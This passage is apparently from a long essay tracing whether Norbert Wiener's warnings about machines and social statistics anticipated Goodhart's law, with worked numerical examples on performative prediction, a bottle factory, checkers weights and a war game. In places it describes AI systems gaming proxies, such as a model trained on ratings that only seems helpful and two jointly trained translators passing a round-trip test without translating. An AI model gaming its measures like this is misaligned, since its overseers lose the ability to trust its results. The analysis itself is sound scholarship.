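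The case against is stronger, because inquiry and control can each occur without the other. A stranger's questions about a village's customs may change the village even if nobody uses the answers. The Bank of England's economists, by contrast, estimated their equations from past records, so their calculations can't have changed how much money people had held. In Goodhart's law, the observation can be harmless, and the problem starts when someone relies on it for control.

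Wiener and Goodhart also expected different kinds of failure. Wiener thought that social scientists would get imprecise results from the start, whereas Goodhart's 1975 sentence is about a regularity that looks reliable enough to use and then collapses. If Wiener was right, social scientists would seldom find a regularity worth trying to use. His view was closer to Ridgway's suspicion that a measure changes behaviour even when managers collect it only for information.

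The anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss, an early reader, did not find a warning about control in the passage either. He replied to Wiener in a 1951 essay, reprinted in *Structural Anthropology* (Lévi-Strauss, 1963), and summarised the argument as two objections: observers influence what they study, and the runs of data are too short. He thought the study of language escaped both. He argued that people, linguists included, do not change how they speak when a linguist works out their grammar, and that written records of some language families go back four or five thousand years.

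As Lévi-Strauss said, a missionary does not change a language merely by understanding it. In Wiener's example, the missionary changes it by writing down a mistaken rule that other people start to follow. Goodhart's law depends on this difference between knowing a regularity and using it, but Wiener treated both as coupling.

### Forecasts that alter events

The economist Oskar Morgenstern, who later founded game theory with John von Neumann, had made both of Wiener's points twenty years earlier, in a 1928 thesis arguing that economic forecasting was impossible in principle. According to Leonard's *Von Neumann, Morgenstern, and the Creation of Game Theory* (2010), he thought economic samples were too small and too varied for statistical methods. He also thought people would react to a forecast and so make it false, whereas an astronomer's prediction has no effect on the stars.

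Wiener could have heard this from Morgenstern, who advised Wiener's circle on economics. But Wiener did not cite him for the argument, and other people thought of the same comparison. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (summer 1948), Merton pointed out that predictions of the return of Halley's comet do not influence its orbit.

Morgenstern's argument is closer to Goodhart's 1975 sentence than Wiener's is, because it includes a reason for the failure. If an economist forecasts a high price for wheat, farmers who believe him plant more, and the price falls. The forecast fails because farmers used it, though they used it to decide how much to plant, not to control the price.

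Merton, an American sociologist, was more interested in predictions that make themselves true. In his example, a bank is flourishing in 1932 until a rumour spreads that it is insolvent. Depositors rush to withdraw their money, and by the end of the next day the bank is insolvent. In a footnote he called the opposite case, a prediction that destroys itself, a "suicidal prophecy", and cited his more general 1936 paper. So people who react to a prediction may make it more accurate or less. Goodhart's law covers only the second case, and Wiener's word "upset" doesn't distinguish between the two.

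### How a public forecast can be correct

In 1954 Herbert Simon answered Morgenstern with a mathematical proof about elections, and Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani did the same for prices. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) give a simple version of the proof in *Performative Prediction*. Unlike a private forecast, a public one can affect the outcome, so the problem is to find a public forecast that is still correct after people have reacted to it.

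Suppose a pollster finds that a candidate would get 60 per cent of the vote if nobody published a forecast. When a forecast puts her ahead, some of her supporters stay at home. For every point by which the forecast p exceeds 50, she loses a quarter of a point, so her actual vote is

R(p) = 60 − 0.25(p − 50)

If the pollster publishes his private figure of 60, she gets 57.5 and he is wrong. If he publishes 58, she loses 2 points and gets 58. The last column below shows the results if voters react six times as strongly, so that she loses 1.5 points instead of 0.25.

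| Published forecast | Vote with a mild reaction | Vote with a strong reaction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 60 |
| 60 | 57.5 | 45 |
| 58 | 58 | 48 |
| 54 | 59 | 54 |

Even with the strong reaction, 54 is a correct forecast. The proof shows that at least one correct forecast must exist whenever R is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the vote jump. The vote can't be lower than a forecast of 0 or higher than a forecast of 100, so it must equal the forecast at some value from 0 to 100. This value is called a fixed point.

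A pollster who doesn't know the formula could try to find the fixed point by publishing each result as his next forecast. With the mild reaction, he would publish 60, 57.5, 58.1 and 57.97, and soon settle on 58. With the strong reaction, he would publish 60, 45, 67.5 and 33.75, and get further from the fixed point each time. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a similar condition for machine-learning models that developers retrain on data the previous version has influenced. Under certain assumptions about the error measure, repeated retraining settles on a stable model if changes to the model affect the data weakly enough.

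### Limits of the proof

Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, objects that to use the result, a forecaster must know a great deal about how people react to a forecast, including how far they believe it. If only half as many voters as the forecaster expected respond to a forecast of 58, the candidate gets 59. The economist Kurt Rothschild showed in 1964 that in one model of a farm market, prices never settle if the public forecast is imperfect.

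Palacio-Vera's own model supports a more hopeful conclusion. It includes people who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, such as drivers who avoid a road they expect to be busy. If there are enough such people, and everyone learns from past errors, a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is, even if the forecaster doesn't know how much people believe him.

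Using a model of a whole economy under uncertainty, Jordan (1980) found in *On the predictability of economic events* that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data. This is true even in an otherwise well-behaved economy.

There may also be no fixed point if the reaction isn't continuous. Suppose the candidate gets 60 per cent whenever the forecast is 50 or less, and 45 per cent whenever it is higher. Every forecast is then wrong. But if the pollster chooses at random, publishing 50 a third of the time and just over 50 the rest of the time, the average forecast and the average vote are both about 50.

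Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that forecasters can always efficiently find predictions that are accurate in roughly this average sense, even when reactions are not continuous. They can also make the predictions accurate on average for many groups of people. But each of the pollster's forecasts would still be wrong by at least 5 points.

Perdomo also shows that an accurate forecast can be useless. Suppose Merton's bank has a 10 per cent chance of failing if an analyst publishes a forecast of zero, and each 10 points added to the forecast raises that chance by 8 points. The only accurate forecast is then 50 per cent, because publishing it raises the chance of failure to 50 per cent. A forecast of zero would be slightly too low, but the bank's chance of failing would be only 10 per cent, and the analyst's average squared error would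 be 0.10 instead of 0.25.

### Wiener's pessimism and Goodhart's "tend to"

The 1954 proof weakens Wiener's argument about coupling. The pollster's forecast strongly affects the vote, but he can still predict the result exactly if he knows how voters will react to the forecast. Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the main difficulties in social prediction are those of private prediction, where the forecast is not published.

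Wiener's other argument, about short runs, is the better of the two. The pollster has to learn from past elections how voters react to forecasts, but there have been few elections, and voters may react differently next time. Tight coupling makes this shortage of data more serious, because he has to estimate the reaction to his forecast as well as the vote itself.

The proof challenges Goodhart's 1975 sentence less, because that sentence is about regularities already observed. Private polls may have predicted votes well for years, but that relationship fails as soon as the pollster publishes his figure. The proof provides a different forecast but does not restore the old relationship. Lucas's correction to the money equation is similar, and Perdomo writes that the Lucas critique is about the same problem.

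The example also supports Goodhart's choice of "tend to", because how much of a regularity remains depends on how strongly people react. If the pollster publishes 60, he is wrong by 2.5 points when voters react mildly and by 15 when they react strongly. If voters ignored him, the old relationship would survive.

A government that uses a regularity for control has a further difficulty, because it wants to change the outcome as well as predict it. If officials forecast a wheat shortage and persuade farmers to plant more, they will be pleased when the forecast turns out wrong. The 1954 proof shows that they can make a forecast that comes true, but it may predict an outcome they were trying to prevent.

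## Did Wiener's warnings about machines with the wrong purpose anticipate the law?

Wiener is better known for his warnings about machines than for his doubts about social statistics. He argued that a machine will pursue the purpose its owner gives it, even if that differs from what the owner wants. This sounds much like the proxy principle, and some of his examples resemble Goodhart's 1975 sentence.

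### Who makes the claim?

Few writers say outright that Wiener anticipated Goodhart. *Norbert Wiener vs Mustafa Suleyman on AI*, an imagined debate between Wiener and a present-day technology executive, is an exception. The fictional Wiener recites the saying about measures and targets and calls it "the formal statement" of his own phrase "colorful imitation". The real Wiener died before the law had a name, so the comparison is a modern writer's opinion.

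Writers more often credit Wiener with foreseeing the dangers of AI in general than with anticipating Goodhart's law. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* presents him as a forerunner of today's critics. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) introduces the alignment problem with a quotation from his 1960 article, then explains it as a principal-agent problem, in which one party acts for another but may not serve the other's goals. This is a weaker claim than saying he anticipated the law, because a principal-agent problem, such as a dishonest estate agent, can arise without anyone measuring anything.

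The fictional Wiener argues that people can't put everything they want into a machine, so they give it something measurable, and the machine optimises that. For example, developers who train an AI model on human ratings may get one that is only good at seeming helpful. The strongest form of the argument is that any purpose people write into a machine is only a proxy, and that a powerful enough machine will optimise the proxy until it no longer tracks the goal. The real Wiener left enough examples to check whether he believed this.

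### Victory on points

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), Wiener worried mainly that machines could act so fast that people would understand what had gone wrong only when it was too late to intervene.

One of Wiener's examples is a machine that decides when to launch nuclear missiles. Its designers can't train it on real nuclear wars, because training would take more of them than humanity would probably survive. They have to use a war game, and somebody has to write the rules for winning. If those rules don't match what the country wants, the machine may win "a nominal victory on points" in a war that destroys the country.

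Suppose the game gives a country 3 points for each enemy city it destroys and takes away 1 for each city it loses. A plan that destroys 10 enemy cities and loses 20 scores 10 points. Peace scores 0, so the machine chooses the war plan.

This fits the proxy principle fairly well. The points stand in for the national interest, and a machine that could plan only small conventional battles might never reach a case where the two differ so badly. But it doesn't fit Goodhart's 1975 sentence, because the scoring was wrong from the start and there is no record of past nuclear wars that could link points to survival.

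The same is true of Wiener's best-known illustration, W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw". A father uses a magic paw to wish for £200. A man from the factory where his son works then arrives to say that the son has died in the machinery and that the company is offering £200 in sympathy. The father has studied no data, so the 1975 sentence does not apply. Even the proxy principle fits only loosely, because the father makes a single wish that leaves out a condition he took for granted, and nobody optimises anything harder and harder.

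Wiener concluded that if we cannot effectively interfere with a machine once it has started, we had better be sure its purpose is the one we really want, and not "merely a colorful imitation of it". But an imitation differs from the original from the beginning, whereas Goodhart's 1975 sentence is about a relationship that holds until somebody tries to use it.

### The bottle factory

The automatic bottle factory that Wiener imagined is a harder case, because its purpose, to produce as much as possible, may have been a good guide at first. The factory makes more bottles than people will buy, and the owner may go bankrupt before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

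Suppose customers will buy up to 100,000 bottles a month at 10 cents each, and each bottle costs 6 cents to make.

| Bottles made in a month | Bottles sold | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 50,000 | $2,000 profit |
| 100,000 | 100,000 | $4,000 profit |
| 150,000 | 100,000 | $1,000 profit |
| 200,000 | 100,000 | $2,000 loss |

If the factory has never made more than 100,000 bottles a month, the owner's records will show that more output always means more profit. He tells the machine to maximise output, and it makes 200,000 a month. After six months he has lost $12,000 and has 600,000 bottles in his warehouse.

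This version meets all four parts of the test. The owner observed a relationship and used it for control, and the relationship failed because the machine flooded the market. However, Wiener did not mention any records, so the owner in his account may have chosen maximum output without looking at any figures.

It is also debatable whether the relationship collapsed. Demand was always 100,000 bottles a month, so the connection between output and profit never changed. The machine reached levels of output that the owner had never seen. If he sold off the stock and went back to making between 50,000 and 100,000 bottles, profit would rise and fall with output as before. By contrast, in Steele's wedding-ring example, restricting ring sales changes how they relate to the number of weddings, even if the number of rings sold was common in the past.

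*Embedded Agency* (2019) likens this kind of failure, the extremal variant, to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. The owner is interpolating when he predicts the profit on 75,000 bottles, because he has seen results for smaller and larger numbers, but extrapolating when he predicts the profit on 200,000. Goodhart's wording is broad enough to cover a failure of extrapolation, since he wrote about "observed" regularities, and the one this owner observed does fail under pressure.

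The bottle factory also differs from the nail factory, the usual industrial illustration of Goodhart's law. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) retells the nail factory story, with a warning that it is apocryphal. Somebody in the nail factory is exploiting the measure, whereas in Wiener's factory every bottle can be perfect and counted honestly.

Wiener himself used the bottle factory to make a point about delay. He compared it to the sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to fetch water and doesn't know how to stop it. The factory's work stops being useful once the market is saturated, as the broom's does once the tub is full.

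### Checkers and the endgame

Another passage in the 1960 article involves real data. Arthur Samuel of IBM had written a program that learned to play checkers (draughts) well enough to beat him after 10 to 20 hours of practice. Wiener described machines of this kind as giving a numerical weight to each of several features of a position, such as the number of pieces and their freedom to move, and choosing the move with the highest total score. Every so often, the machine stops playing and uses its record of past games to work out which weights best match the games that were won. The score is therefore a proxy for winning, based on a statistical regularity.

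These machines were clumsy in the endgame because they mostly used the same weights throughout the game. The weights suited most of the game, when the main task is to attack, but not the end, when few pieces are left and the task is to get into position. Wiener suggested that the machine should work out a separate policy for the endgame.

The endgame example meets the first two parts of the test more clearly than the bottle factory does, because the machine learns a relationship from past games and uses it to choose moves. The score is also less reliable in the endgame. But it would be just as unreliable there if nobody had ever used it to choose a move, so the example fails the causal part of the test.

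The machine's own play could still make the score less reliable overall. Suppose the side with the higher score wins from 80 per cent of middlegame positions but only 60 per cent of endgame positions. If a quarter of all positions are endgames and the rest are middlegames, the score predicts the winner 75 per cent of the time. A machine that trades pieces often might reach the endgame so early that half its positions are endgames, and the figure would then fall to 70 per cent. Using the score for control would have caused the fall, even though the score is as reliable as before within each stage. Wiener didn't make this argument, and the effect is mild.

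*Embedded Agency* calls extremal failure "especially scary" because it often comes with little or no warning. Checkers gives much more warning, since anyone can see the endgame coming by counting the pieces.

### When the opponent learns

Wiener came closest to Goodhart's 1975 sentence when he considered a machine playing a board game from its opponent's point of view. A machine with fixed weights plays so rigidly that a trick that beats it once will always beat it. If the machine can learn, he wrote, tricks that used to work may stop working.

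In his 1964 book *God and Golem, Inc.*, Wiener gave some possible weights. Command of the board, mobility and the number of pieces might be weighted 9:4:4 at first, and 10:3:2 after the machine has reviewed its games. Suppose a chess player has learned to trap the machine by offering it three pawns, and the machine gives up one unit of command if it takes them. With the old weights, taking the pawns scores 3 × 4 − 9 = 3, so the machine takes them and loses. With the new weights, taking them scores 3 × 2 − 10 = −4, so the machine leaves them alone.

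This example passes all four parts of the test. The player has seen in past games that the trap works, and she uses it to win. The trap then stops working because the machine has learned from its losses to her. In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, this is adversarial failure, much like the banks' response to the corset.

Wiener, however, was explaining why a learning machine plays better than a rigid one. He did not present the mechanism as a law or draw any conclusion about statistics or government. The mechanism also needs an opponent who learns, whereas the couples in Steele's example break the link between rings and weddings without opposing anyone.

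Wiener's military examples describe regularities that held even when someone exploited them. Nelson fought boldly because the record of earlier battles showed that his enemies were inexperienced at sea, and Napoleon relied on the rigidity of an Austrian general. Neither enemy adapted in time. In 1961 Wiener added the mongoose, which learns the rhythm of a cobra's strikes during a fight and almost always kills it, because the cobra keeps striking in the same way. Goodhart wrote that regularities "tend to" collapse, which allows for such cases, but Wiener explained better than Goodhart when a regularity will last.

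### Dubarle's governing machine

The passage in Wiener's books that comes closest to Goodhart's 1975 sentence as a claim about government was written by Père Dubarle, a Dominican friar who reviewed Wiener's 1948 book in *Le Monde* in December of that year. Wiener quotes the review at length in the 1954 edition of *The Human Use of Human Beings*, his popular book on cybernetics and society.

Dubarle imagined a *machine à gouverner*, a machine for governing. It would collect information about matters that seem to show "a certain statistical regularity", such as public opinion and the market, then predict what was likely to happen and find the best policy. But he doubted that its predictions would be stable. Politics, he wrote, is like a game whose rules change over time, partly because the players react to the results so far.

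This has nearly everything the test requires: regularities, a government that uses them for control, and predictions that fail because people react. The main gap is that Dubarle's players react to the results of the game in general, which need not come from the government's control. His example, the 1948 Gallup poll that wrongly predicted Thomas Dewey would beat Harry Truman, doesn't fill the gap, because a poll does not control an election.

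Dubarle thought predictions could be stable if most people were too ignorant to resist a skilled player who exploited them, or if they willingly left decisions to a few. Goodhart's sentence is more pessimistic because ignorance doesn't always protect a regularity, as the couples in Steele's example show.

In his reply to Dubarle's review, Wiener agreed that cybernetics needed anthropologists and philosophers. He feared that rulers would use such machines, or equally mechanical political methods, to control everyone else, but he did not address Dubarle's point about players who react.

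In *God and Golem*, Wiener described economics as a game whose rules undergo important revisions about every ten years. His example was the first aluminium skyscraper, which would alter all future demand for structural steel. Like the Bessemer process in his 1948 book, this change has nothing to do with control. In the same passage he praised Benoit Mandelbrot's work on commodity markets, which he said fluctuate partly from "the very contemplation of" their own irregularities. He had made the same point about the stock market in 1948, and both remarks are about observation rather than control.

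### What the other books add

The monkey's paw story was already in the 1954 edition of *The Human Use of Human Beings*, though there the father wishes for only £100. The 1950 first edition probably had some form of the warning too, because Wiener cited that edition in 1961 when he returned to the subject of magic.

In 1954 Wiener thought machines could be dangerous in two ways. A machine that cannot learn follows its instructions literally, like the monkey's paw. One that can learn is more like the genie in the bottle, and nothing obliges it to make the decisions we would have made. By 1961, in a chapter added to his 1948 book, he had come to think that learning machines also follow their instructions literally. Samuel's checkers program may have changed his mind. It could revise its own weights, but only to win more games, and it could not learn that something mattered more than winning.

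*God and Golem* adds that the danger grows with the machine's power. Wiener wrote that "a partial and inadequate view of human purpose" had done fairly little harm until then, but only because people lacked the technical means to do much with it. In the bottle factory, an order to maximise output is harmless and even profitable if the old machinery can make no more than 100,000 bottles a month. If the owner doubles capacity and leaves the order unchanged, he starts to lose money.

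This is the closest Wiener came to the proxy principle. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* reaches a similar conclusion mathematically, and *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* makes almost the same point but attributes it largely to Goodhart's law. The second paper also compares it to overfitting, where a model keeps improving on its training examples while getting worse on new ones.

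But Wiener was writing about harm, whereas the proxy principle is about a measure that gets worse. He thought the stated purpose had always been inadequate and that human weakness had hidden this. The two descriptions lead to the same result in the war game and the bottle factory, but Wiener's warnings don't cover the employer who hires by test score, whose measure gets worse as she selects more strictly even though her hires keep getting better.

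Wiener gave another example in the same book. He wrote that producing more food is safe when hunger is the great threat, but that once hunger has gone, overproduction becomes a problem of its own and old maxims about thrift also need checking. He compared people in this situation to space travellers, whose bodies have always relied on gravity and who need handles to hold on to without it.

In this example, the link between food and welfare weakens partly because people acted on it successfully, so the example fits the causal part of the test better than the checkers endgame does. However, people knew of the link from common experience, not from recorded data, and Wiener was more interested in the change of circumstances than in its cause.

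He also came close to the measure-and-target saying, without stating it, when he proposed a test for machine translation. One machine translates a text from English into Danish, and an independent machine translates it back. If a reader of English can't recognise the result as equivalent to the original, the translation has failed. Wiener called this test necessary but not sufficient.

Wiener's translation test works quite well as a check on two machines built by different people. If an engineer trained them together to pass it, they could hand the English text back and forth unchanged and get a perfect score without producing a word of Danish. Wiener's requirement that the machines be independent prevents this, but he did not explain it that way or consider what would happen if someone made the test a target. He preferred to have an expert human translator correct the machine, as a teacher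 corrects a pupil.

| Example | Was the guide sound at first? | 1975 sentence | Proxy principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| War game | No | No | Yes |
| Monkey's paw | No | No | Loosely |
| Bottle factory | Possibly | Only if the owner had past records | Yes |
| Checkers endgame | Yes, for most of the game | Observed and used, but use is not the main cause | Partly |
| Trick against a learning machine | Yes | Yes, within a game | Yes |
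| More food | Yes | Partly, though without recorded data | Yes |

### Different remedies

Wiener's main advice was to state the purpose correctly and to make sure people can stop the machine in time. He thought the second part was harder than it sounds, because someone who can switch a machine off still has to know when to do it. He compared such a person to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who can't stand because he can't sense his body's position. The owner of the bottle factory has the same trouble. If he inspected the warehouse every month, he would lose $2,000 instead of $12,000.

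Wiener said he would hate to ride in the first car that steered itself by photoelectric cells unless it had a handle for taking over. He had less faith in fail-safe devices, such as a pump designed to empty itself rather than explode when it breaks down, because they help only against dangers that someone has already recognised.

Neither piece of advice addresses the problem Goodhart described. British officials in the early 1980s knew that they wanted low inflation, so a clearer statement of their purpose would not have told them how fast to let £M3 grow. They needed to know whether the link between £M3 and inflation would hold. Goodhart's warning to distrust statistical regularities would not have helped the father in "The Monkey's Paw", who hadn't relied on one. Davies's advice in *goodhart as epistemologist*, to target the thing you care about, is closer to Wiener's remedy than to Goodhart's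 warning.

Wiener comes closest to Goodhart in his dislike of rigid policies. He wrote in *God and Golem* that a society must eventually reconsider its "old optimization", because inventions and changes in population outdate it. He thought that every generation or so, people should reassess what science contributes to a stable society. Reviews that infrequent would have been far too slow for the Bank of England, whose equation for M3 began to fail within months of the 1971 reform.

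### Samuel's reply

Samuel answered Wiener's 1960 article in *Science* that September. He denied that machines could be original in Wiener's sense. He argued that a machine is not a genie, that it has no will of its own, and that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's or follow from them by rules the programmer supplied.

Samuel's reply answers Wiener's claim that machines can escape their makers' control, but it doesn't address the bottle factory. A factory with no will of its own, doing exactly what its owner told it to do, will still fill the warehouse. If anything, Samuel's description fits the monkey's paw better than Wiener's talk of originality does, since the paw also adds nothing to its instructions. The reply also doesn't bear on Goodhart's 1975 sentence, because Samuel was arguing about where a machine's intentions come from, not about whether its weights would go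 on predicting wins.

In 1964 Wiener conceded that in one sense the designer had built all of the machine's unexpected intelligence into it. But he pointed out that if Samuel had foreseen all its new habits, he should have beaten it easily. He also acknowledged that Samuel was no expert at checkers and had won again after more instruction and practice.

### Did Goodhart know Wiener's work?

There is no sign that Goodhart drew on Wiener. The notes to *Problems of Monetary Management* refer to research on money and banking, and when Goodhart later explained where the law came from, he described the failure of the money equations and mentioned no earlier writer on machines. The word "control" in the 1975 sentence isn't evidence of a link to cybernetics either, because central bankers already used it, as in the title of the Bank of England's 1971 paper, *Competition and credit control*.

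Wiener had also given monetary economists little reason to read him. He wrote in *God and Golem* that he had avoided advising them on cybernetics because he expected a flood of superficial work. He considered it a sham to apply precise formulae to quantities as vague as theirs. Wiener could still have influenced Goodhart indirectly, since the ideas of feedback and control were widely known by 1975. But Goodhart didn't need Wiener's stories to notice the problem, because he had watched an equation fail at the Bank.
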